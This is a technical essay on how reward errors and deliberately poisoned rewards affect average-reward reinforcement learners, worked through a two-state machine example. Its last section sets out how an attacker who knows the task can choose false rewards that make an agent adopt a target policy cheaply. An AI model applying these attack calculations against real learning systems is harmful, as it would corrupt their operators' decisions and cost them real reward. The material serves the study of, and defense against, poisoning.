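The thresholds for Worn and Good have the same size but opposite signs. Adding x in Worn is the same as adding x everywhere and then subtracting it in Good, and adding x everywhere doesn't change the ranking.

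A smaller error can reverse the ranking if it affects several rewards. If the rewards for slow steps are 0.06 too low and those for fast steps and repairs are 0.06 too high, both averages equal 0.56, and any larger error of this pattern makes fast look better. This threshold is close to the general bound of 0.05. Slow's true average is 0.1 higher than fast's, so if each average moves by at most Δ, the ranking cannot reverse while Δ is below 0.05.

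Small reward errors don't change the agent's choices if no actions are tied. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) proves that in a communicating task where exactly one action in each state satisfies the Bellman equation, those actions stay the same as long as the reward error is within some margin. It also proves that adding random normal noise to the rewards removes all ties with probability one. The margin can still be tiny when two actions are nearly tied, but choosing the wrong one then lowers the long-run average only slightly, because the 2Δ bound still holds.

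### Reward errors and transition errors

An agent can also be wrong about where its actions lead. Let θ be the transition error: for each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the true and assumed probabilities of every next state, then take the largest such total. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best averages of two communicating tasks that differ in both ways. The best averages differ by at most

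Δ + span × θ,

where the span is that of the best policy in the task with the higher best average. They use the bound to analyze a learning algorithm for tasks that change over time.

The proof takes the best policy of the higher-paying task, with average ρ′, rewards r′, transitions P′ and relative values h′, and runs it in the other task, with rewards r and transitions P. The Poisson equation gives the policy's shortfall on a step from state s:

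ρ′ − r(s) = [r′(s) − r(s)] + Σ [P′(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s)] h′(s′) + [Σ P(s′ | s) h′(s′) − h′(s)].

- **Reward error.** The difference r′(s) − r(s) is at most Δ.
- **Transition error.** The differences in probability multiply relative values. Only gaps between relative values matter here, because the differences in probability add up to zero, so this part is at most span × θ.
- **Change of state.** The last bracket is the expected change in relative value during the step. Over T steps these changes cancel except for the difference between the starting and final states, which is at most the span. Dividing by T makes it vanish in the long run.

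The span multiplies only the transition error because a false reward affects the total only on the step when it arrives. A wrong transition puts the agent in a different state, whose relative value includes everything the agent will gain or lose from then on.

For a fixed policy, Boone and Gaujal halve the transition part of the bound, and so does Ortner (2024) in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*. They can do this because θ counts each shift in probability twice, once for the next state that loses it and once for the one that gains it. If running the machine slow actually wears it out with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, θ is 0.2 and the halved bound is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The actual average falls from 0.6 to about 0.514, a drop of 0.086.

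In a sluggish version of the machine, slow's two switching probabilities are 100 times smaller. A good machine wears out with probability 0.001 per step, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.005. The machine still spends five sixths of its time in Good and earns an average of 0.6 per step, but a repair takes 200 steps on average and the span is 120. Raising the chance of wear by 0.001 now causes the same drop of 0.086. A reward error of 0.1 in Good moves the average by 0.083 in either version.

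Ortner and colleagues caution that knowing the span of only one task may not be enough to apply the two-sided bound, because the higher average may belong to the other task. The two spans need not be close. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a task's span under its stated transitions can differ from its span when those transitions may vary within a limited range, and that the two values can be chosen independently. This problem does not arise in pure reward poisoning, where θ is zero and the span drops out of the bound.

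### Error growth in other objectives

Reward errors look much worse in episodic and discounted tasks, where researchers usually measure total reward. The standard result for these tasks is the simulation lemma, which compares the value of one policy in two versions of a task. Lobel and Parr give the lemma for both kinds of task, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) restates the discounted form. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

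| Objective | Quantity measured | Limit on the effect of reward error Δ | Limit on the effect of transition error θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode of H steps | Total reward | HΔ | θH(H − 1)/4 |
| Discounted | Discounted total | Δ/(1 − γ) | γθ/(2(1 − γ)²) |
| Average | Reward per step | Δ | θ × span/2 |

If each reward can be wrong by up to Δ = 0.01, the total for a 1,000-step episode can be wrong by 10, a discounted value with γ = 0.99 by 1, and the long-run average by 0.01. These errors differ mostly because they are in different units. Dividing the episodic error by the episode length H, or multiplying the discounted error by 1 − γ, gives Δ. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) uses such a rescaling to treat discounted and average reward together. It scores every policy by Σ μ(s) r(s), where μ for a discounted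 task gives more weight to states that the agent reaches early. The weights add up to 1 under either objective, so a reward error moves the score by at most Δ.

The effect of a transition error differs between the objectives by more than a change of units. Even when measured per step, it can grow with the horizon H or with 1/(1 − γ), whereas the average-reward bound depends on the span, which may be small however long the task runs. Lobel and Parr show that the standard discounted bound is also very loose. For γ = 0.99 and a transition error of θ = 0.1, it allows a value error of 495, although no value can exceed 100. Their sharper bound is about 83. Without transition error, the sharper bound reduces to Δ/(1 − γ), so the reward part of the standard bound was already exact.

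Their worst case, which the span rules out, starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 and always leads back to itself. In the altered task, each step has a small chance of leading to a second state that gives no reward and has no exit. However small that chance, the long-run average drops from 1 to 0. The average-reward bounds exclude this case by requiring the original average to be the same from every starting state.

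### Relative values and slow mixing

Actions depend on relative values, and these have no limit as simple as Δ. Suppose every reward in Good reads e too high, and treat the error as a reward that pays e in Good and nothing in Worn. Under slow, a machine that starts Good leads one that starts Worn by e on the first step, and the expected lead shrinks by a factor of 0.4 per step, as it does with the true rewards. The error therefore changes the difference between Good and Worn by

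e + 0.4e + 0.16e + … = e/(1 − 0.4) = e/0.6,

or about 1.67e. In the sluggish machine, the lead shrinks by a factor of only 1 − 0.001 − 0.005 = 0.994 per step. The same error now shifts the difference by e/0.006, or about 167e, although it still moves the average by only 5e/6.

Ortner derives an exact formula that explains the increase. A reward e in state j lowers the relative value of any other state i by e times μ(j), the share of time spent in j, times the expected travel time from i to j. Here j is Good, μ(j) is 5/6, and the expected travel time from Worn is 2 steps in the original machine and 200 in the sluggish one, which again gives 1.67e and 167e.

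The mixing time under slow rises from two steps to about 200, and general bounds grow with it. Wei and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the relative values are adjusted so that their long-run average is zero, no relative value is larger in size than five times the longest mixing time of any policy. Their definition of mixing time uses a slightly stricter test of closeness. Because relative values are linear in the rewards, an error of at most Δ shifts each one by at most 5Δ times this mixing time. Wei and colleagues remark that the mixing time plays almost the same role in their analysis as 1/(1 − γ) does in a discounted task.

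Rakhsha and colleagues bound the error in the difference between any two choices of state and action by 2Δ/α, where α measures how much the next-state probabilities overlap for the two least similar choices. In the original machine, these are running slow and repairing. Running slow leads to Good with probability 0.9 and Worn with probability 0.1, while repairing leads to each with probability 0.5, so α is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the bound is 3.33Δ. A fault that adds Δ in Good and subtracts Δ in Worn reaches this bound. For slow and repair in the sluggish machine, α is 0.006 and the bound is 333Δ. When two choices have no possible next state in common, as is common in large tasks, α is zero and the formula gives no finite bound.

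A large error in relative values can cause a bad decision while the loss in average reward stays within the 2Δ limit. Suppose the operator of the sluggish machine can pay a fee to replace a worn machine immediately. A good machine is worth 120 more than a worn one, but an ordinary repair has a small chance of succeeding on that step, so a replacement is worth a fee of up to about 119. If the meter reads 0.1 too high in Good, the operator will pay up to about 136. At a fee of 130, the operator will therefore choose to replace the machine and lose about 10.6 each time. Replacements happen only about once in 1,001 steps, so the true average falls by 0.011, from 0.600 to 0.589, which is well within the 2Δ limit of 0.2.

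Rakhsha and colleagues use a general rule for comparing two policies that differ in only one state. The difference in their long-run average rewards equals the loss in relative value from one use of the worse action, times the share of time that the policy using it spends in that state. Slow mixing can make the loss from each mistake very large, but the long-run average also depends on how often the agent visits the state where it can make that mistake.

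### Fixed totals and constant error rates

The errors so far have stayed the same throughout the run, but Ortner and colleagues also allow them to change from step to step. The errors then add up over the states that the agent visits. Suppose the transitions are correct and an agent follows the truly best policy for T steps. If the false changes total at most C, they move its observed average over those steps by at most C/T. The starting state can add a difference of up to span/T between the expected average and ρ*.

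This calculation holds the policy fixed. A learner that changes its behavior because of the false rewards may lose more than C in true reward.

If a constant fraction ε of rewards is false and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average can be wrong by up to ε, however long the run lasts.

| Steps T | Largest shift with C = 20 | Largest shift with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
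| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

In the two-state machine, an attacker limited to readings between 0 and 1 does best by reporting 0 on slow steps and 1 during repairs. Fast steps already give a reward of 1, so the attacker does not change them. Slow and fast then appear equally good when ε is about 0.107. Above that fraction, a learner that simply averages its readings will rank fast above slow however much data it collects.

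If false readings can be any size, a very small ε does not protect such a learner. If one reading in a thousand is 1,000 too high, the observed mean rises by 1. Learners can give less weight to extreme readings, but Maity and Mitra prove that, in discounted tasks, no method can remove all the error caused by a constant fraction of false rewards.

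## Does a short burst of false rewards wash out?

False rewards can distort a learner's estimates long after the readings become accurate again. The estimates recover fully if the learner keeps trying every action often enough. If it avoids an action because a false reading made it look bad, that one reading can reduce total reward by more than a hundred times its own size. A learner that never explores can lose an unlimited amount of reward.

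### How one estimate forgets

The simplest way to estimate the mean reward of an action is to average all its readings. After n readings, each has weight 1/n, so a reading that is wrong by 100 shifts the estimate by 100/n. A learner can compute this average one reading at a time by moving its estimate a fraction 1/n, called the step size, of the way towards the nth reading. The running average in reward centering instead uses a constant step size α, which gives recent readings more weight. A false reading then has weight α when it arrives, and every later reading multiplies that weight by 1 − α, so after k more readings it is α(1 − α)^k.

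| Later readings | Weight of a false first reading in a sample average | Weight with α = 0.1 | Weight with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.035 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000003 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | practically 0 | 0.0000004 |

With a constant step size, accurate readings lose their influence as fast as false ones. If readings vary at random, an estimate with α = 0.1 never becomes more precise than an average of 19 readings, no matter how long the run, whereas a sample average keeps getting more precise.

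Convergence theorems therefore usually require step sizes that shrink, but not too quickly. Their sum must be infinite, so that the learner can correct an error of any size, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that random noise dies out. Three sequences that qualify for average-reward Q-learning are (log n)/n, 1/n and 1/(n log n). They forget at very different speeds. Suppose an estimate is wrong by some amount at the 10th reading and all later readings are accurate:

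| Step size on the nth reading | Error left at the 1,000th reading | Error left at the 1,000,000th reading |
|---|---|---|
| (log n)/n | less than a billionth | practically 0 |
| 1/n | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1/(n log n) | about a third | about a sixth |

All three errors eventually vanish, but with 1/(n log n) no practical run is long enough.

### One false reward in Differential Q-learning

A learner in a continuing task keeps many estimates, and they depend on one another. Differential Q-learning, the 2021 algorithm by Wan and colleagues, keeps a relative value Q(S, A) for each action in each state, and one number R̄, its estimate of the best average reward. Like centered Q-learning, it adds αδ to Q(S, A) and ηαδ to R̄ after each step, but its δ has no discount factor:

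δ = R − R̄ + max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A).

If a reward is off by e, the TD error δ is also off by e, so Q(S, A) moves by an extra αe and the average-reward estimate R̄ moves by an extra ηαe. Every state's update uses R̄, so the next update is biased whichever state it is for.

For the two-state machine, one set of correct values is 0.2 for slow, 0 for fast and −1.0 for repair, with R̄ = 0.6. Averaging each update over the possible next states removes the effect of chance, so with these values and accurate rewards, every δ is zero. If the meter reads 10 too low on one slow step, δ is −10. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, this lowers the value of slow from 0.2 to −0.8 and R̄ from 0.6 to 0.1.

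Slow now looks worse than fast, so an operator who always takes the action with the highest value runs the machine fast. The next reward is an accurate 1, but the update is wrong all the same:

δ = 1 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1.0) − 0 = 0.4.

The low R̄ adds 0.5 to δ, and the drop in the best value in Good from 0.2 to 0 subtracts 0.1, so δ = 0.4. A repair also gives δ = 0.4. Both values therefore rise, and R̄ rises with them.

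| Estimate | Before the false reading | Just after it | After many steps without slow | After slow has had many more trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, slow | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Good, fast | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worn, repair | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| R̄ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The learner updates only the actions it takes, so the values of fast and repair rose by 0.4 while the value of slow did not change. Slow was 0.8 below fast just after the false reading and ended 1.2 below it. An equal rise in all three values would have done no harm, since only the differences between them matter.

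The shared estimate gives no warning of this. R̄ settles at 0.5, which is the correct average for an operator who always runs fast.

How far one reading moves the shared estimate depends on the algorithm. An older family, RVI Q-learning, replaces R̄ with a function of the table, such as the value of one chosen state-action pair. A false reward on that pair changes the subtracted number by the full αe, while a false reward elsewhere does not change it at first. In a queuing task with 88 pairs, Wan, Naik and Sutton found that RVI Q-learning performed poorly when the chosen pair was rarely visited. An error in the value of such a pair would also last longer, because only visits to the pair correct it.

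The method in *Burning RED* (Rojas and Lee, 2024) learns several shared numbers from versions of the same error δ, including one that describes how low rewards fall in bad cases. A single false reward can disturb all of them at once. Rojas and Lee's 2025 method tracks quantiles of the reward, such as the median, and updates each estimate using only whether the observed reward is above or below it. A reward of −1,000,000 therefore moves each estimate no further than a reward slightly below that estimate would. This limits the damage to the reward estimates, but an action value that learns from the ordinary δ would still move by α times the whole error.

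### How the error spreads with discounting

Discounted Q-learning without centering has no shared estimate of the average reward, so a false reward directly changes only one table entry. The error reaches other entries only when the agent moves into the affected state, so it spreads backward along transitions.

Suppose state A leads to B, B leads to C, and the reward for leaving C is recorded once as 10 too high. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this error raises C's value by 1. If the agent next moves from B to C, B's value rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.1, and a later move from A to B raises A's value by about 0.01. States that never lead to C are unaffected. In Differential Q-learning, the error spreads backward in the same way, but it also changes the average-reward estimate R̄, which is used in every later update.

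Errors that make an action look worse spread less than errors that make it look better, because the update uses only the highest action value in the next state. In the example above, when the value of slow falls by 1.0, the highest value in Good falls by only 0.2, because fast is then the best action. If the value of the best action rises by 1.0, the whole increase can pass to earlier states.

The shared estimate also helps correct an error common to all values. Suppose all values are too high by the same amount and the learner updates every pair once per round. With discounting, each round multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.999 for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, so the error takes about 693 rounds to halve. In Differential Q-learning with n pairs, the factor is 1 − αηn, because high values raise R̄, which lowers every later update. For the machine, this factor is 0.85, so the error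 halves in about five rounds.

### When the limit stays the same

The convergence theorem for Differential Q-learning holds from any starting values. After the last false reward the table contains some set of numbers, and the learner might as well have started with them. Finitely many false rewards therefore leave the limit unchanged, provided the theorem's assumptions still hold:

- **Connection.** The task is communicating.
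- **One solution.** The Bellman equation fixes the action values up to a common constant.
- **Step sizes.** They shrink in the way described above, and the step size for a pair depends on how often the learner has updated that pair.
- **Continued trials.** Every pair receives at least some fixed share of all updates, and the updates are spread evenly enough that no pair falls ever further behind.

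Under these assumptions, R̄ converges to the best average reward with probability one, and so does the true average reward of the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state. The common constant in the table also returns to what it would have been without the false rewards, because every update, whether its reward is true or false, changes R̄ by exactly η times the change in the sum of all action values. In the machine example, R̄ equals half that sum plus 1 in every column of the table. When R̄ returns to 0.6, the sum must return to −0.8, which restores the original values. The third column does not contradict the theorem, because an operator who never runs slow violates the last assumption.

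In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024) repaired and extended the theorem. They found that the 2021 proof's argument that the estimates stay bounded was wrong, and they supplied a valid one, so one huge false reward cannot set off endless growth. Their result also allows a bias in each update, as long as the bias shrinks to zero relative to the size of the estimates. They needed this for tasks in which actions take an unknown amount of time, but shrinking reward errors also meet the condition. A finite total amount of corruption is therefore sufficient for recovery but not necessary. If the reward at step n is false by 1/√n, the errors add up to about 2,000 over a million steps and keep growing without limit, yet the learner still converges to the right answer.

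*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) removed the assumption of a single solution and extended the theorem to weakly communicating tasks. One of its test tasks has two states, in which staying earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. Staying forever in either state is optimal, and the values of staying in the two states can differ by up to 1. In ten runs of 20,000 steps, Differential Q-learning ended at different points in this range. A false reward could permanently change where the values settle in this range. This does no harm, because after enough steps every policy that takes the highest-valued actions is optimal.

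Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025) present the newest extension in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*. It covers tasks whose steps vary in length and gives conditions under which the values settle at a single point instead of drifting within a set of solutions. They mention follow-up work by Yu and Heidt on tasks that split into parts with different best averages.

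None of these theorems says how long recovery takes. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) does give a rate, for a version that updates every pair in every round with a constant step size λ. With high probability, the span of the error after t rounds is at most

(1 − λ(1 − b))^t × the starting span + a noise term,

up to the paper's modified definition of span, where b is a number below 1 that depends on the task. If the burst ends at round zero, whatever damage it did is part of the starting span and fades geometrically. A shift common to all values does not count as damage, because it has no span. The bound does not cover an agent that updates only the action it takes.

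### Which clock sets the step size

Basing step sizes on a separate count for each pair affects how long errors last. Most practical programs use one step size for the whole table, either constant or shrinking with total time. Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, point out that the experiments in the 2021 paper did not use separate counts either. A state first visited at step 100 gets the first and largest step size in the sequence if it has its own count, but the hundredth if the step size depends on total time.

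With a global step size of 1/t, a false value for a rarely tried action can be practically permanent. Suppose the operator tries slow once every 200 steps. Each trial at step t removes a fraction 1/t of the error in slow's reward estimate. Because the trials are so infrequent, the error halves only when the run becomes about 2²⁰⁰ times longer. If the step size is instead based on a separate count of slow trials, the error halves each time that count doubles.

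A global clock can even make an error grow. Blaser and colleagues study differential TD-learning, a related algorithm that estimates the relative values of a fixed policy. They prove that it converges with a global clock when the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. When the data come from a different policy, they prove convergence only under extra conditions, such as a small enough η.

*On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (Antrobius and Zhang, 2026) constructs a case in which the algorithm diverges with a global clock. The smallest example has 25 states: a normal state, 23 rare failures and one recovery state that follows every failure. The policy that produces the data spends about 96% of its time in the normal state. With a global clock, the equation for the algorithm's average motion is stable for η below 1/550 or above 3/550, and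 unstable between these values. At η = 1/275, the estimates oscillated and diverged in simulation. With separate counts, the algorithm converges for every positive η.

All the rewards in that simulation were zero, so it directly tests what happens to a past error. The algorithm is linear, so if two runs share the same transitions and only one contains a false reward, the difference between their estimates evolves as if every later reward were zero. In the unstable range, one false reward can therefore cause an error that grows even after the rewards become accurate. Antrobius and Zhang proved that the algorithm's average motion is unstable, but not that the algorithm itself diverges with probability one. It is still an open question whether Differential Q-learning can fail in the same way.

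### Lock-in

A false reward can also have a lasting effect because it changes what the learner does next. The learner tries an action less often when it looks bad, and only more trials can correct the estimate of that action's value. The following figures are illustrative calculations for the two-state machine, not experimental results.

Suppose the operator knows the transition probabilities, averages the observed rewards for slow and fast, and follows the policy that looks better. In 1% of its choices in Good, it tries the other action. The first reading for slow is false by −100, so the meter shows −99.28 instead of 0.72. All other readings are accurate. After n slow steps the mean reading is

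0.72 − 100/n.

Slow's apparent average is five sixths of its mean reading, so it matches fast's 0.5 when the mean reading reaches 0.6. This happens when 100/n = 0.12, where n is the number of slow steps, or after about 833 slow steps. Until then the operator mostly runs fast, the machine is Good half the time, and a slow step occurs about once in 200 steps, so recovery takes about 167,000 steps. At a loss of 0.1 per step, the single false reading reduces the total true reward by about 16,700.

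If observed rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the worst false reading for slow is 0, an error of −0.72. Correcting it then takes only about 6 visits to slow, which take 1,200 steps and lose 120 in reward. Limiting the range of the readings reduces the loss but not its ratio to the error, which is about 167 with or without the limit. The same ratio applies to a burst. If the first 50 slow readings are all 0, their errors total 36 and the loss is about 6,000.

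The direction of the error matters even more than its size. Suppose the first reading for fast is 100 too high, while slow's readings are accurate. The operator prefers fast and runs it on almost every step in Good, so accurate readings arrive quickly. Fast stops looking better after about 500 fast steps, which take 1,000 steps in all and lose about 100 in reward. An error of the same size that makes the best action look bad does 167 times as much damage here.

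When the learner uses a sample average, a false reading does less damage the later it arrives. A reading that is 100 too low after 10,000 accurate slow steps shifts the mean by only 0.01, which doesn't change the ranking. With a constant α of 0.1, the same reading lowers an accurate estimate by 10 whenever it arrives, but slow ranks first again after 42 more trials. The learner loses 840 in reward over the roughly 8,400 steps this takes, one twentieth of what it loses after an early false reading with a sample average. If readings must lie between 0 and 1, a single false reading lowers an accurate estimate by at most 0.072, which is too little to change the ranking.

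More exploration shortens lock-in but lowers reward once the estimates are correct. The next table is for the earlier learner that averages its readings and whose first reading for slow is 100 too low. Its figures are based on the machine being Good half the time until slow looks best again.

| Share of choices in Good used to explore | Steps until slow looks best | Reward lost by then | Later cost of exploring per 100,000 steps |
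|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.1 per step without end | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,670,000 | 167,000 | 17 |
| 1% | 167,000 | 16,700 | 170 |
| 10% | 16,700 | 1,670 | 1,600 |

In Wan, Naik and Sutton's queuing experiments, the agent acted at random on 10% of steps throughout. Its average reward typically leveled off at about 2.6 per step, while the best possible average was close to 2.7.

A learner might instead explore less and less over time. If the operator tries the other action with probability 1/t at step t, slow gets infinitely many trials in an endless run, but only about 7 in the first million steps. Discounted Q-learning converges if every pair is updated infinitely often and the step sizes meet the required conditions. The average-reward theorem requires every pair to get a fixed share of updates, which this schedule does not provide. Wan, Yu and Sutton attribute the difference to the update,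 which is not guaranteed to bring two different tables closer together without discounting.

A learner can also shorten lock-in by discarding old data and restarting its estimates, or by using a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme readings. Both methods still need new trials of the avoided action. If a trial can cause permanent damage, as with the breakable machine, the learner may have to either risk a trap or never correct its false estimate.

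## How can an attacker install a chosen policy, and what does it cost?

If nothing limits the size of false rewards, an attacker who knows the task can make any policy look best to an average-reward agent by lowering the rewards for actions that policy would not take. An agent that learns from experience will then try those actions less and less often, so the attack's cost per step falls towards zero, while the agent's loss of true reward per step stays the same. Rakhsha and colleagues proved the cost results in their 2020 conference paper, the central study of poisoning against average-reward agents. Their extended version, from the same year, adds discounted agents and attacks that change rewards and transitions together.

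### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker knows the whole task but not the agent's algorithm, so it relies on the agent performing well. It assumes that a planning agent picks the policy with the highest average under the rewards it sees, and that a learning agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T. Rakhsha and colleagues call full knowledge of the task a standard assumption in poisoning work. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) drops this assumption for an episodic, discounted setting.

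Against a planning agent, the attack succeeds if the target policy's observed average reward exceeds that of every other deterministic policy by at least the margin m. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The comparison has to exclude random policies because one that runs the machine fast except for one choice in a million earns almost the same average reward as one that always runs it fast, so no attack could separate their averages by a fixed margin.

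The task must also be ergodic, because false rewards in a state that a rival policy never visits could not change the rival's average.

### Checking one state at a time

As the number of states grows, there are soon too many rivals to compare with the target one by one. With S states and A actions in each, there are A^S − 1 rivals. If each state has two actions, that is 15 rivals for four states and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that if the target beats every neighbor, meaning every policy that differs from it in exactly one state, by at least m, then it beats every rival by at least m. The attacker therefore needs to check only S × (A − 1) policies, which is 4 for four states and 100 for a hundred.

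The proof has two steps:

- **The target is the only best policy.** A neighbor earns less than the target only if its one non-target action loses relative value. If every neighbor earns less, every non-target action must therefore do so. A rival that uses several such actions suffers a loss each time it takes one, so it also earns less than the target.
- **The margin carries over.** Take a rival that differs from the target in several states. Because the target is better, switching to the target's action in at least one of these states raises the rival's average. Repeating this removes one difference at a time until a neighbor is left. That neighbor is at least m below the target, and the original rival earns even less.

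The lemma also holds for discounted reward, and *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses that version to study how agents can protect themselves.

### The required reduction

Suppose the attacker leaves the target policy's own rewards unchanged, so that the target's average stays the same. Consider the neighbor that takes action a in state s. If the attacker lowers the reward for a in s by x, the neighbor's average falls by μ(s) × x, where μ(s) is the share of time that this neighbor spends in s. The smallest reduction that creates the margin is therefore

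x = (ρ(neighbor) − ρ(target) + m) / μ(s).

If this number is negative, the target already leads by more than m and the attacker doesn't need to change anything. The attacker can calculate the reduction for each action separately, because each neighbor uses exactly one non-target action and the target uses none. The calculation always has a solution, so an attacker with no limit on false rewards can install any policy. A limit, such as a meter that cannot read below 0, can make the attack impossible.

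For the two-state machine, suppose the target policy is always fast and m = 0.05. The machine offers a choice only in Good, so the only neighbor is always slow. It earns 0.6 against 0.5 for fast and spends five sixths of its time in Good. The required reduction is

(0.6 − 0.5 + 0.05) / (5/6) = 0.18.

The attacker makes the meter show 0.54 instead of 0.72 on slow steps. The observed average of slow is then 5/6 × 0.54 = 0.45, which is 0.05 below the average of fast.

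Of this 0.18, 0.12 cancels the true advantage of running slow. When the operator otherwise always runs fast, one slow step earns 0.28 less immediately but lowers the chance of wear by 0.4. A good machine is worth 1.0 more than a worn one, so the net gain is 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.28 = 0.12. The other 0.06 creates the margin. It equals m/μ(s), where 1/μ(s) = 1.2 is the average number of steps between the neighbor's visits to s. The same margin requires a larger change to each reward in a rarely visited state, because the attacker has fewer rewards there to move the average.

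### The smallest change that works

An attacker who fears detection may want to keep the largest change to any reward small, and can do so by spreading the attack over several rewards, including those that the target policy earns. The table compares three ways to install fast with m = 0.05.

| False rewards | Largest change | Observed average of slow | Observed average of fast | Attack cost per step if the operator always runs fast |
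|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pays 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fast pays 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Slow pays 0.63, fast 1.09, repair 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The true loss is 0.1 per step in all three cases.

Any successful attack on the machine's rewards must change at least one of them by 0.09 or more. The attacker has to shift the difference between the two average rewards by 0.15. Lowering the reward for slow by d shifts it by 5d/6, and raising the reward for fast by d shifts it by d/2. Raising the reward for repair by d shifts it by d/3, because fast spends more time in Worn. The three changes together shift the difference by 5d/3, which reaches 0.15 at d = 0.09.

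In larger tasks, the attacker can find the best combination with a convex program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. Rakhsha and colleagues also give bounds that need no such program. If X is the largest required reduction from the formula above, the smallest possible largest change lies between

(α/2) × X and X.

Here α is the overlap between the next-state probabilities of the two least similar choices. For the machine, α is 0.6, so the bounds are 0.054 and 0.18, and the actual value of 0.09 lies between them.

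The upper bound comes from the attack that only lowers rewards for non-target actions. The lower bound holds because reward errors can shift the difference in relative value between two choices by at most 2Δ/α. A successful attack must shift one of these differences by at least X, so Δ must be at least αX/2.

Slow mixing makes α small, which allows attacks that use much smaller changes than X. In the earlier example of the sluggish machine, the operator can either repair a worn machine or pay a fee, now 100, to replace it immediately. Replacement is better, with an average of 0.6194 against 0.6 for repair. An attacker wants the operator to choose repair, with a margin of 0.01.

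With replacement, the machine is Worn only once in 1,001 steps, so the required reduction is (0.0194 + 0.01) × 1,001, or about 29.4. The fee has to look like 129.4. But the attacker can also reach its goal by changing every reward by only 0.088, lowering the reward in Good and raising both the reward for repair and the fee. These small changes add up over hundreds of steps and make a good machine look about 29.4 less valuable relative to a worn one. The bounds here are 0.074 and 29.4, so the best attack is close to the lower bound.

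Slow mixing does not always help the attacker. If all transitions between Good and Worn in the original machine became 100 times rarer, the lower bound for installing the fast policy would drop from 0.054 to 0.00054. The attacker would still need changes of at least 0.09, because the slow and fast policies would each spend the same share of time in each state as before.

### Attacking an agent that learns

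A learning agent acts before it knows which actions are best, and the attacker falsifies its rewards as they arrive. Rakhsha and colleagues use the same false reward table as for a planning agent, replacing each reward with the table's entry for the action taken. To the agent, the poisoned task looks like an ordinary task with fixed average rewards, so the usual guarantee on its regret still applies. But the guarantee now applies to the observed rewards, and the attacker's target policy has the highest observed average.

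A low regret limits how often the agent can deviate from the target. With slow at 0.54, each slow step looks worse than a fast one by 0.06 in relative value: it pays 0.46 less, and the lower chance of wear is worth only 0.40. These losses add up to the observed regret, apart from a term of at most 1 for the difference between the starting and final states. If R is the expected observed regret, the expected number of slow steps is therefore at most

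(R + 1) / 0.06.

The general bound has the same form. The expected number of non-target choices is at most

(μ_max / m) × (R + 2V),

where μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbor spends in the state where it differs from the target. V is the largest relative value of the target policy in size, after adjusting the relative values so that their long-run average is zero.

If the attacker falsifies only slow steps, the attack cost is 0.18 for each of them and zero for all other steps. The next table assumes, for illustration, that the operator's observed regret is √T. Its last column is for an operator who always runs fast.

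| Steps T | Observed regret | Limit on slow steps | Limit on total cost with slow at 0.54 | The same limit per step | Total cost with fast at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,683 | 303 | 0.03 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 16,683 | 3,003 | 0.003 | 150,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 166,683 | 30,003 | 0.0003 | 15,000,000 |

Lowering the reward for slow has an average cost per step that tends to zero, although the total cost can keep growing. Raising the reward for fast costs 0.15 per step forever, because the attacker must raise the reward every time the agent behaves as the attacker wants. After a million steps, the operator has lost close to 100,000 in true reward under either attack, more than 30 times the total cost of the first attack.

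Like raising the reward for fast, the attack with the smallest individual changes has the drawback of altering the reward on every step. It does so by 0.09 each time, because it also changes the rewards for fast and repair. In the sluggish machine, falsifying the fee for one replacement takes as large a change as 334 steps of these small changes combined. Falsifying the fee still requires less total change in the long run if the operator tries replacement ever more rarely. An attacker who wants to hide individual changes may therefore choose a different attack from one who wants to keep the total low.

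The attacker also has to choose the size of the margin, m. With a small margin the attacker changes each reward less, but slow looks almost as good as fast, so the operator may try it far more often. For the machine, multiplying the reduction per slow step by the limit on the number of such steps gives a total cost of at most (1 + 0.1/m) × (R + 1), where R is the observed regret. If R is 1,000, the total cost is at most about 11,000 for m = 0.01, 3,000 for m = 0.05 and 2,000 for m = 0.1.

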